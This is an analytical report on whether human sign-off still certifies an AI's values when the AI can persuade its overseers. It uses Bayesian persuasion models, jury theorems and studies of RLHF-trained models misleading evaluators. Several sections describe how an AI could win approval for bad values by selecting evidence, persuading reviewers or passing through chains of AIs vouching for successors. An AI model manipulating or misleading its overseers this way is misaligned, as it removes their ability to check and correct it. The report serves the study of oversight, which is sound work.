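# Does human endorsement still certify values when AI can persuade people of almost anything?

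## What human endorsement is meant to certify

Developers of advanced AI systems rely on people to check the systems' values. People rate a system's answers during training, approve the written principles its developers want it to follow, and monitor its behaviour afterwards to correct it if something goes wrong. Developers treat approval as evidence that the values are good and disapproval as a reason to change something. Since about 2017, some AI safety writers have asked whether approval is still evidence once the AI under review is very good at changing people's minds. A persuasive enough AI might win approval for both good and bad values.

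In this report, endorsement is a person's considered approval of a value, a rule or an AI's conduct. A sign-off is a formal endorsement, such as a vote to adopt a set of rules. An overseer is anyone whose approval developers use to check, train or correct an AI, such as a paid rater, a member of a company's policy staff or, in some schemes, an ordinary user. To certify values is to give good reason to believe that they are the right ones. The persuader is whoever chooses the arguments and evidence that an overseer sees, and is usually an AI here. This definition leaves out intentions because, as the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes, writers define persuasion and deception in different ways, often through notions such as intention and belief that are hard to apply to a language model.

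### Where approval enters the making of an AI

Human endorsement first enters as ratings. Usually, paid raters compare two of a model's answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the first so that its answers score well on the prediction. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an idealised version in *Corrigibility* (2017). His "approval-directed" agent represents human preferences by people's answers to questions of the form "how happy would you be if I did this?" Such an agent works towards approval, so approval is more than a final check on what it does.

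That makes persuasion possible even if nobody intends it. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, warned in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that training on naive customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and so lock in their existing misconceptions. Someone who wanted a persuasive system could use much the same training process. She estimated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with each person reporting their opinions at the end. She added that these reports would be an imperfect signal, since what people say right after a conversation may differ from what they believe or will later act on.

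People can also sign off on written rules, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and gives it final authority over all its other guidance. The company mostly prefers cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules, and accepts that this makes the model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. A person who approves the document therefore approves a few fixed prohibitions and, for the rest, a description of a character. Anthropic also expects to revise the text, and says that parts of its current thinking may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect". The listed authors include "several Claude models" as well as people (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

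Beyond ratings and rules, there is the hope that people will notice what training got wrong. Anthropic calls AI training "still far from perfect" and says that any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, which people must be able to find and correct before they spread. For now, it therefore asks Claude to put not undermining human oversight above its broader ethics, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, and to hold to this when people try to convince it that harmful behaviour is justified. This report is concerned with the reverse case, in which the model's arguments change the overseer's mind.

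Christiano's essay gives the best-known reason for thinking that this kind of correction can work. A "corrigible" AI is one that helps people find and fix its mistakes and keeps them in control. Suppose such an AI has learned its overseer's preferences only roughly. What it has learned still includes the overseer's preference that it learn them better, so it will help correct its errors. It will also try to give any successor it builds the overseer's actual preferences rather than its own distorted copy. Designers therefore need only begin somewhere within a set of good-enough starting points, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction."

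Wei Dai took up that picture in his 2022 post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* and pointed out that the overseer's preferences may be distorted too. An overseer may give too much weight to a current ideology, not want to hear arguments against their own moral beliefs, or be unprepared for messages that an AI has optimised to persuade. Correction brings the AI closer to the overseer, but it brings both closer to good values only if the overseer's judgement is sound or tends to become so. An AI could match its overseer exactly while both were wrong, and "certify", as defined above, concerns whether the values are right, not whether they match.

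### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the worry is this:

1. Overseers' endorsement is the check on an AI's values.
2. A strong enough persuader can get overseers to endorse almost any value.
3. Endorsement that a persuader could have had whatever the merits says little about the merits.
4. The AI under check is the persuader, or controls the persuader.

*Conclusion:* the overseers' endorsement does not certify the AI's values.

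Premise 1 describes a practice, and it holds to the extent that developers have no other way of telling good values from bad. If they could read a system's values directly from its internal workings, the conclusion about endorsement would still be true, but it would matter much less. Anthropic's own reliance on human oversight has a similar time limit, since oversight is meant to guard against extreme risks while people develop other mechanisms.

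Premise 2 is a conditional claim about a capability, so accepting it doesn't require believing that any existing system is strong enough, or that anyone could talk overseers into literally everything. How far present systems can move people is a question for experiments. Barnes described a way for an AI to persuade people without arguing for each bad value separately against an alert opponent, and the premise may look less plausible than it is to someone who imagines only that kind of argument. In her test for "highly competent persuasion", a person is told that they are about to talk to an AI that can fake videos and images and may be lying to them, and then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources for the next few days. It then only has to bring the person back before the effect wears off, and from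 then on the person asks it what to think. Barnes put at 15% the chance that this becomes technically possible at least a year before AIs can plan strategically over long periods, and called her figures "very made-up numbers".

Premise 3 is a general point about evidence, not specific to AI. Suppose a wine competition gives a gold medal to every bottle that a certain agent enters, because he knows how to handle the judges. A medal on one of his bottles is then no reason to expect good wine. The strength of approval as evidence depends on how much likelier it is for good values than for bad ones, which is called the likelihood ratio. The words "could have had" matter because an AI with good values might decline to use its full powers of persuasion and win approval on the merits, while an AI with bad values would use them. If the overseers cannot tell from their own experience which has happened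 to them, the two approvals look the same in the record.

Premise 4 separates the argument from a general complaint about persuasion. Advertising, political campaigns and friends also sway overseers, but overseers aren't evaluating them. Under premise 4, the AI being evaluated is the overseer's main source of information. This is true to some extent at every stage described above. For example, raters read explanations that the model wrote for its own answers, and Claude models contributed to the text that sets out Claude's values. Christiano hopes for an AI that will help him find out whether he built the right AI, stay informed about its behaviour, and clarify his own preferences. Those are good things to want, but they also mean that much of what the overseer knows about the AI comes through the AI.

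An AI can persuade people without looking like an advocate. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a more recent forum post, rejects the comparison to a salesman and a customer. It argues that trusting a capable assistant will be in a person's interest nearly all the time, and that the open question is whether the person will notice the few claims that are wrong.

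Christiano also responds to this part of the argument in his essay. If an agent is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative, he wrote, it should not be hard to predict that the overseer will object. He argued that judging whether someone is being misled is much easier than devising the deception, and that a smarter agent will judge this better. An AI that acts on predicted approval would then not use its persuasive powers. He cautioned that this reasoning mostly applies to situations like those the AI trained on, and that it does not address whether the part of the AI that predicts the overseer is reliable.

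Even if this conclusion is correct, the AI's values may be good and the overseers may be right to approve them, though their approval may still be poor evidence that the values are good. If an AI with excellent values argued brilliantly for them, the overseers' endorsement would give outsiders little reason to believe the values were excellent, just as it would for an equally persuasive AI with bad values.

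### Where the argument came from

The sentence closest to premise 3 is a reply in a comment thread. Stuart Armstrong's *Hacking humans* (2017), a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates three things people mean by an AI "hacking" a human: getting the person to do a specific action, changing the person's values, and overwhelming the person's independence so completely that they become a weak part of the AI. Armstrong wrote it mainly to link to from longer posts.

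In the comments, a reader, Dagon, asked how an AI would differ from a very charismatic person. Armstrong answered that we often sort methods of persuasion by how well they work. We consider a quiet, rational twenty-minute chat fine, raving at a mob dubious, and keeping someone awake for twenty days while repeating one message brainwashing. He worried that an AI could get the results of the dubious methods while using only the respectable ones. Dagon then asked when changing people's minds is bad, given that universities do it. Armstrong's answer, which he called formal, was that if an AI can convince any human of any belief under some condition, then that condition is not enough to constrain the AI, and "the process is unlikely to be truth-tracking". He added that a condition might also be inadequate for other reasons.

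Armstrong's remark applies fairly directly to overseers. The condition here is whatever rules govern the AI's contact with them, such as text only, an hour a day, or polite rational discussion. If the AI could bring them to any belief it chose under those rules, an outsider could infer from their final belief what the AI chose. Armstrong was talking about beliefs in general, though, and the argument here is about values.

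Dai supplied that step in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a post from late 2018. He noted that machine-learning systems behave sensibly on inputs like those they trained on but can fail badly on unusual ones, including "adversarial examples" that someone has found by searching for inputs that cause failure. He saw no reason to expect human values to be free of this weakness.

One of Dai's two problems can arise even with a well-meaning AI. In trying to find out what people most want, it could in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values, and when they ask it for help it could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. The other problem is deliberate manipulation, where Dai thought attack had an advantage over defence. Whether a target has accepted a value is easy to measure, so an AI can easily learn to make that happen.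 A defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting off all outside contact would protect people but greatly hinder their own moral development. Some readers replied that people can reason slowly and explicitly as well as react, and that explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions in which it evolved. Dai thought that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, namely bad arguments that people find convincing.

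Later writers mostly asked how much of this to expect. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) quoted Dai's scenario of "AI-powered memetic warfare" that leaves everyone effectively insane, but did not think it likely. He expected slow progress in persuasion, improving defences, and a modest decline in how well people reason together. Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, rated persuasion, apart from the rest of alignment, as perhaps a tenth as large a problem as the more standard scenarios of AIs seeking power. She also argued that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate through brief contact with strangers, and that political campaigns seem to change few minds. She worried more about a world that has solved alignment "according to a narrow definition" while people remain too poor at philosophy to keep persuasion from distorting their reflection on what they value.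 This worry is close to the argument's subject, because the AIs in such a world could be doing what their overseers endorse.

More recent posts come closer to the idea of certification. *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) starts by asking what could lead someone to trust an AI's word for good reason, rather than because the AI is superhumanly persuasive. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that if people's goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, the usual alignment aim of "help people achieve their goals" is unclear, as is nearly every variant of it.

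### Two weaker claims

Approval can be informative even when raters get tired, disagree with one another and miss errors. If raters approve of good conduct 70% of the time and bad conduct 40% of the time, each approval is weak evidence, but a thousand approvals from raters who err independently are strong evidence. Developers can improve the evidence by adding raters, training them better or giving them more time. Christiano's basin relies on this tolerance for error, since overseers who are right more often than not can go on making corrections. The argument concerns more than ordinary mistakes because Premise 2 removes this tolerance. A persuader strong enough to satisfy the premise would bring the two percentages together and push the raters' errors in one direction, so adding more raters would not help.

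Premise 2 also differs from the claim that an AI can lie to people. An overseer whom an AI has deceived about the facts can in principle check them, and developers can try to train systems that state no falsehoods. These measures would not necessarily stop Dai's wrong but persuasive moral argument. Every factual statement in it might be true, with the fault in an omission, an analogy that does not hold, or a moral premise that nobody can look up. Armstrong's "safe" methods raise the same difficulty, because people would ordinarily recommend a calm and truthful conversation as the cure for deception. Barnes thought even a careful effort to make AI truthful would be hard to carry out without locking in people's existing biases and assumptions. A guarantee that an AI never lies would therefore remove only some of the ways in which premise 2 could come true.

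## When a sign-off carries information

Premise 3 is a claim about probabilities, so some simple arithmetic can test it. Suppose reviewers read an AI's proposed values and sign them off. How far this should move an outsider depends on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(sign-off, if the values are good) ÷ P(sign-off, if the values are bad)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the values are good after a sign-off equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the probability that people would approve good values to the probability that they would approve bad ones. If the ratio is 1, the sign-off leaves the odds unchanged. So the question to ask about any sign-off is whether these people would have approved if the values had been bad. Their sincerity, effort and intelligence matter only to the extent that they change how likely that is.

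The approval rates in this example are invented. An outsider starts with a probability of 0.5 that the values are good. Reviewers who have met no persuader approve good values 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time, a ratio of 4.5, so their sign-off raises the outsider's probability to 0.82. If a strong persuader then argues for whatever values are under review, approval might rise to 95% for good values and 90% for bad ones. The ratio falls to 1.06, and a sign-off raises the probability only to 0.51. The reviewers approve good values slightly more often than before, but their approval carries almost no information because they now approve nearly everything. A refusal is still informative, because they refuse bad values twice as often as good ones. It lowers the outsider's probability to 0.33, but it happens less than one time in ten.

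Real reviewers may do worse than the invented ones even when nobody is trying to persuade them. *EduPanel* (2026) presents a system of three AI models that judges teaching videos. To test whether experts would notice its mistakes, the developers planted errors among its outputs. The experts accepted 90% of the correct outputs and 56% of the planted errors, so their acceptance had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6.

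Planting errors is a good way to estimate the ratio, but it only partly works for values, because whoever plants the bad values must already know which values are bad. Flagrantly bad values are easy to identify, so a trial could test whether an AI can persuade reviewers to approve them. It would not measure how often reviewers approve subtly bad values, which is the rate that matters most.

### Adding reviewers

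Asking several reviewers helps much less if they have all heard the same persuader. Three independent approvals from unpersuaded reviewers multiply the odds by 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91, which raises the outsider's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. Three approvals from reviewers who heard the same persuader multiply the odds by only about 1.2, even if those reviewers err independently after hearing the case. Under that assumption, it would take 28 of them to match one unpersuaded reviewer. If they always reach the same verdict, three approvals provide exactly as much evidence as one.

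The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people's errors may not be independent even if they vote in secret and never talk to each other, because they may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that, as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict converges to the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If a persuader assembled the evidence, that limit is the probability that the persuader did not mislead the jurors.

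People can make the same mistake with documents. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents produce the research people use to judge whether the next, more capable AI is safe. In its example, ten papers each offer evidence that the next AI is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, the risk looks low. But if they all rest on one unproven theory of how such systems behave, the true risk is much higher, and a reader can reach the wrong conclusion even after finding no fault in any single paper.

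Reviewers can share an error without hearing any argument. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites a study of mammogram reading in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. Two radiologists who have seen the same wrong suggestion are not giving independent opinions. The paper therefore recommends hiding an AI judge's verdict from the people who audit it, and auditing a random sample of the cases on which reviewers agree, since they may have made the same error.

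Even partly independent reviewers are useful. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93 because they missed different things. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. These reviewers were AI systems, not people, and we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from the result because Litvak did not count false alarms. But it suggests that a varied panel might still share a blind spot for omissions, and a persuader who chooses what reviewers see can always leave something out.

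### The honest persuader

So far the persuader has argued for any values under review. An AI with good values might argue only for good ones. Suppose the persuader does this with probability *h*, and otherwise argues for any values. Suppose too that when it doesn't argue for bad values, the reviewers judge them unaided and approve 20% of them, as before. They then approve 95% of good values and a fraction 0.2*h* + 0.9(1 − *h*) of bad ones.

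| *h* | Approval of bad values | Likelihood ratio | Probability of good values after a sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 0.83 |

The sign-off is now about as reliable as the outsider's trust in the AI, but the overseers wanted it as evidence of whether they could trust the AI.

Two features of *h* make this harder than it looks. First, *h* depends on the AI's judgement as well as its honesty, because an AI that sincerely mistakes bad values for good ones will argue for them as hard as a dishonest one. Second, *h* is the probability that the AI would hold back *if the values were bad*. When the values under review are the AI's own, *h* depends on how an AI with bad values behaves, and a general impression that AIs are mostly honest is not enough to estimate it. Suppose 90% of AIs would hold back,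 half of all AIs have bad values, and all the AIs that would not hold back have bad values. Then *h* is 0.8, and the ratio is 2.8 instead of 3.5.

People already face a version of this circularity. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed in *A minimal viable product for alignment* that researchers build an AI just aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning its successors. A commenter in a LessWrong thread about the post remarked that people assessing a colleague's safety proposal implicitly rely on the colleague's good intentions, even when they couldn't tell a safe proposal from an unsafe one. Another wrote that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected to look secure while being insecure.

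This reliance isn't viciously circular, because people have grounds for trusting colleagues other than the proposal in front of them. They could have independent grounds for trusting an AI too. Christiano's argument that an approval-seeking AI would predict the overseer's objection to manipulation is one such ground, if it holds, and evidence from the system's internal workings would be another. The reliance becomes viciously circular when the only grounds for *h* are earlier sign-offs from overseers who were listening to the same AI.

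A track record on questions with checkable answers is the most natural independent ground, but its relevance to values is uncertain. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this under the name of generalisation: train an AI on tasks that people can check and hope that its good performance carries over to tasks that they can't. The difficulty, they point out, is that nobody can directly measure whether it has carried over without being able to judge the uncheckable task. Their paper also describes a chain in which a first agent, assumed not to be scheming, helps to vouch for a second, which helps to vouch for a third. Chains like this leak. If trust in each agent were 95% of trust in the one before, and the first deserved complete trust, the AI ten steps on would have an *h* of about 0.6 and its sign-offs a ratio of about 2. (The 95% is invented too.)

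In the table, a perfectly honest persuader raises the ratio only slightly, from the reviewers' 4.5 to 4.75, while a dishonest one removes nearly all the information in their approval. But the table assumes that an honest AI stays silent about bad values. If its warnings instead cut approval of bad values to 5%, the ratio at *h* = 0.9 would be about 7, which is better than the reviewers managed alone. At *h* = 0.5 it would be only 2. An AI's arguments can therefore make a sign-off more informative, but on these figures overseers need good reason to trust it first. The approval rates here are assumptions; the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion can be used to work out which rates a persuader could achieve with an audience that knows its strategy.

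### Selection without intent

Approval can lose its value even when no one tries to persuade the reviewers. Unpersuaded reviewers approve bad values only 20% of the time. But if a team drafts ten bad versions of a rule, shows each to a different reviewer, and keeps whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That is almost the rate that the strong persuader achieved. If the ten drafts were good, at least one would almost certainly pass, so a sign-off is only about 1.1 times as likely when the drafts are good as when they are bad. The record would still show approval from a careful reviewer who had never heard an argument for the rule.

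Training an AI on ratings is a search of this kind on a much larger scale. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes how a team that picks prompts or trains a model by a judge's scores gets more of whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's errors, so the scores can keep rising while clinical performance stalls or declines. Suppose a reviewer's score is the sum of a draft's real quality and the reviewer's error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The highest-scoring of a thousand drafts will score about ten points above average, of which only about one is quality. That draft is still better than a typical one, but by much less than its score suggests, and the gap grows with the size of the search.

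In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) ran essentially this experiment on scientific reports. They gave AI agents the same data on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. A short paragraph told each agent which side it believed, but none was told to cheat. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite conclusions, and on the immigration question they did so even after the experimenters scrambled the data to remove any real effect. Yet a separate AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training examined 40 of the reports and passed 78% of them by majority vote. The AI reviewer's pass rates for the two sides did not differ significantly, so a pass from it was almost no evidence of which side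 was right (a likelihood ratio near 1).

The reviewers were asked to look for major errors of method, and may have been right that there were few. But they couldn't see the other 99 analyses in a summary of the chosen one. Miao and colleagues propose having agents run many reasonable analyses of the same data and report what share of them would have produced a claim at least as extreme. Something similar for values would be a record of every draft and argument the AI tried before the one that won approval. That seems worth asking for whatever one thinks of the AI's intentions.

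Commenters on the LessWrong thread about Leike's post discussed how often a search for approval ends in something good. One asked readers to imagine all the ten-page documents that a human evaluator would take for a good alignment proposal, and then to ask what fraction really are good. Being good is a complicated requirement beyond looking good, so exponentially fewer documents must meet both. Another commenter illustrated this by supposing that 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. An AI picking at random among the promising ones would almost never pick a correct one, and selecting more strongly for how promising they look would not help.

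The reply was that this depends on how people evaluate. Its writer agreed that fooling the evaluator is obviously easier in short evaluations, but argued that in long ones, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, "it rapidly becomes easier to just do good work". Debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, tries to supply such critics. The writer also objected that the counting argument applies equally to human authors, yet it isn't true that nearly all their work is persuasive rubbish. The commenter who gave the figures accepted that more time would shrink the set of persuasive proposals, perhaps from 2³⁰⁰ during training to 2¹⁵⁰ after an expert had thought for five years, but maintained that the core point was still correct.

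I give the reply about human authors more weight than it got in the exchange, because we learn little from counting documents unless the author picks among them at random.

Human authors mostly arrive at a proposal by trying to work out what is true, which steers them towards the small set of correct proposals. Another participant suggested that an AI that learns by imitating such authors might inherit some of this tendency. An AI that learns by maximising reviewers' scores is steered towards correct proposals only to the extent that reviewers can tell which ones are correct.

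Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation, including in alignment research. In the thread, though, he thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, and put his hopes in people who use AI systems to help them find flaws. He added that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than missing a good one, since more computing power can make up for the misses. But more searching also gives bad proposals more chances to be approved. If reviewers wrongly approve one bad candidate in a thousand, a search through a thousand bad candidates has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

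How informative a sign-off is also depends on what is being approved. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking experimental work, which people have long practice in evaluating. He is less optimistic about conceptual work, where the main check is that "humans think about it". Proposals about values are mostly conceptual work.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of selection is dangerous even when no AI is scheming. Training on human feedback removes only the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors concentrate where review is weakest. Some will also be unlike human errors. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do and a reviewer may not think to check. In most sciences, later experiments expose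 such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks this safeguard, because the first sign of an over-optimistic assessment could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

The direct evidence that training on approval teaches models to mislead is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, had people judge answers from models before and after training on human feedback, with three to ten minutes for each answer. The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Gizmodo's *Human Feedback Makes AI Better at Deceiving Humans, Study Shows* reported that evaluators became 24% more likely to approve wrong answers to questions and 18% more likely to approve faulty code.

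A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. In the question-answering task, the model answered questions about a story, but the software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the answer could not be worked out. The model that scored the answers never saw the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When the re-examiners restored the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

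This suggests that training on approval favours convincing answers over correct ones mainly when the judge cannot check them, which may be the case for many moral questions. The researchers who re-examined the study repeated only one of the experiments and did not rerun the study with human evaluators. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems tuned to users' reactions.

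## Models of a persuader who chooses the evidence

The approval rates in the previous section were invented, but the theory of Bayesian persuasion can derive such rates for an audience that reasons perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who wants a particular decision can often make it more likely just by choosing what evidence the decision-maker will see, up to a limit that depends on what the decision-maker believed beforehand.

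### An AI in the prosecutor's place

Their model has a sender and a receiver, here an AI and an overseer. Before seeing any evidence, both assign the same probability, called the prior, to a proposed value being good. The AI then chooses a signalling scheme, a rule that fixes how likely each possible message is if the value is good and if it is bad. A scheme could be a set of tests, a choice of expert witnesses or a policy on which proposals to recommend.

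In Kamenica's (2019) *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, the sender first picks the scheme, and the receiver sees which one he picked. Chance then settles the facts and produces a message. The receiver updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts. Economists call the sender's position commitment, meaning that he may design a lopsided test but can't replace it afterwards, or hide or falsify the result.

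Because the receiver is rational, her possible beliefs after the message, weighted by how likely each is, must average to her prior. Suppose an overseer gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and knows that the AI's presentation will raise it to 0.5. Then she should already be at 0.5. Any chance of moving her up must therefore come with a chance of moving her down. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only constraint her rationality puts on the persuader, so he can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior.

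"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Here the AI is the prosecutor and a human overseer is the judge. Out of 100 proposed values, 30 are good, and the overseer approves a value if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. With no evidence, she refuses everything and is right 70 times. With complete evidence, she approves the 30 good values and is right every time. An AI that maximizes approvals can get more than 30. It recommends all 30 good values and, with probability 3/7, each of the 70 bad ones, which adds about 30 more. A recommended value is then exactly 50% likely to be good, so she approves all of the roughly 60 recommended values, and about half of those approvals are mistakes. She judges 30 good values and about 40 bad ones correctly, so she is right about 70 times, the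 same as with no evidence.

The AI has not deceived her about anything. She knows that only 30 of the proposals are good, what the recommendation policy is, and that the AI designed it to win approvals.

The limit on approvals follows from the averaging constraint. Call the prior *p*, the overseer's threshold for approval *t*, and the share of proposals she approves *q*. Her belief is at least *t* whenever she approves and at least 0 whenever she refuses, so her average belief is at least *q* × *t*. That average must equal *p*. Therefore

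*q* ≤ *p* ÷ *t*

which is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, in the example. (If the prior is already above the threshold, she approves everything and the AI has no reason to show her anything.) To reach the limit, the AI must leave her certain that every value she refuses is bad, and barely willing to approve the rest. Its evidence is as strong as her threshold requires and no stronger. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio of her sign-off is 7/3, which is just enough to carry her from 0.3 to 0.5.

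A stricter overseer therefore gets better evidence:

| Overseer approves at | AI recommends bad values | Share of proposals approved | Approvals that are sound | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% of the time | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.7 | 18% of the time | 43% | 70% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 5% of the time | 33% | 90% | 97% |

The overseer approves all the good values in every row. A threshold of 0.9 suits an overseer who thinks a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. But even one who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad would do better to announce 0.9 and hold to it. If the AI expects her to give way at 0.5, it will supply only enough evidence to reach 0.5. The higher threshold also helps only if strong enough evidence exists. If the best possible test would raise her confidence that a value is good only to 0.8, then with a threshold of 0.9 she would refuse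 every good value along with the bad ones.

The same arithmetic limits how often an AI can get bad values past her, and the limit is loosest for values that already look nearly acceptable. Suppose she thinks a certain kind of proposal has a 2% chance of being good, and her threshold for approval is 50%. The AI can then win approval for about 2% of the bad proposals of that kind. If she starts at 45%, it can win approval for about 82% of them.

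### What a strict overseer has to know

Raising the threshold works only if the overseer knows how the AI selected the evidence. Suppose she sets it at 0.9 and believes that the AI recommends only 5% of bad values, when in fact it recommends everything. She approves every proposal, thinking each is 90% likely to be good, but only 30% are. Even with a threshold of 0.99, she could be fooled by an AI that she wrongly believed to be even more selective.

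She also needs an accurate prior. If she thinks 30% of the proposals are good but only 5% are, about half of her approvals in the bottom row are sound, rather than nine in ten. Getting a reliable prior for values is difficult for the same reason that planting bad values in a trial is.

Some institutions make the selection of evidence public. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and to the medical journals that consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Readers of a registered trial know what the researchers set out to test. The nearest equivalent for AI is weaker. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats deployment as a commitment, because a company that releases a model fixes its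 weights and therefore how it converses. The paper suggests that users can learn how the model converses from its past answers to them and others. Fixed weights stop the AI from changing its policy halfway through, but they don't reveal what the policy is. Users can learn from past answers how often the AI recommends bad values only if somebody later finds out which values were bad.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other form of communication with a rational receiver gives the sender a larger gain. Commitment helps the persuader because it makes his messages worth listening to. The 60% is therefore an upper limit for any AI facing an overseer who reasons this well, whether or not the AI can commit itself.

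### Advice on many proposals at once

In the prosecutor example the overseer gains nothing by listening. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, asked how much she could gain when one misaligned AI advises her on many questions together. The AI sees a string of *n* bits, which the overseer has to guess. She scores a point for each bit she gets right, and the AI scores a point for each bit she guesses to be 1. If each bit stands for a proposed value and 1 means "good", the AI wants approvals and the overseer wants accuracy. As before, she knows the AI's signalling scheme.

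Let R₀ be her expected score if she guesses from her prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos proved that, when the AI uses a scheme that is best for itself, her expected score is at most (*n* + R₀) ÷ 2, which is halfway between R₀ and a perfect score. Since guessing the more likely value of each bit gives an expected score of at least *n* ÷ 2, her expected score with the AI is at most 3/2 of R₀.

The proof relies on a conflict between her accuracy and the AI's approvals. When a bit is really 0, the AI scores if she guesses 1 and she scores if she guesses 0, so the more 1s she guesses, the less accurate she can be. The AI can always get a fair number of 1s by drawing a second string at random from the prior and showing her both strings without saying which is real. Wherever either string has a 1, she thinks the real bit is at least 50% likely to be 1, so she guesses 1. The AI's best scheme must do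 at least as well as this one, which limits her accuracy.

As with the single proposal, she gains nothing unless the bits are correlated. Yachbes and Tardos constructed a six-bit example in which she expects 3.1 correct guesses from her prior and 3.9 with the AI's help, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. This rules out 5/4 as a general limit. The exact limit is unknown but lies between 1.26 and 1.5. In the same example, the AI gets her to guess 1 on five of the six bits on average, although only 2.9 of them are 1. About two in five of her approvals are therefore wrong, even in a case chosen to show how useful a misaligned adviser can be.

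These results put an upper limit on how much an overseer can gain from misaligned advice, but they don't show that she gains anything. If she knows the persuader's scheme, she is still guaranteed to do no worse than she would on her prior alone, because she can always ignore the advice.

### Bare assertion and checkable evidence

An AI may have no evidence to offer except its word. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of this case in 1982, and economists call it cheap talk because the sender can say anything, true or false, without penalty. An AI that wants approval for every value would send any message that won approval for bad values as well as good ones, so the overseer would learn nothing from it. Her belief would stay at 0.3, and she would refuse. A rational overseer therefore approves only if she was ready to approve before the AI spoke.

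Some information gets through when the two sides' interests partly overlap, and in Crawford and Sobel's model the messages can be more precise the closer those interests are. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that when the sender commits in advance to how it will report, closer preferences can instead reduce how much it reveals. In the table above, for example, an overseer who lowers her threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 moves closer to the AI's preference for approving everything, and the AI responds by recommending more bad values.

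In a third kind of model, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed in 1981, the sender can't lie but can leave things out. A rational audience can sometimes still learn the whole truth, through what economists call unravelling. Suppose every AI has a safety score from 0 to 10, which it can show or withhold but not alter. If overseers assume that a silent AI has an average score, 5, then every AI above 5 gains by showing its score. The silent ones now average about 2.5, so those above 2.5 show theirs too. This continues until only an AI with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it, so overseers can infer that a silent AI has the lowest score. Under these conditions, their endorsement would be excellent evidence that an AI is safe.

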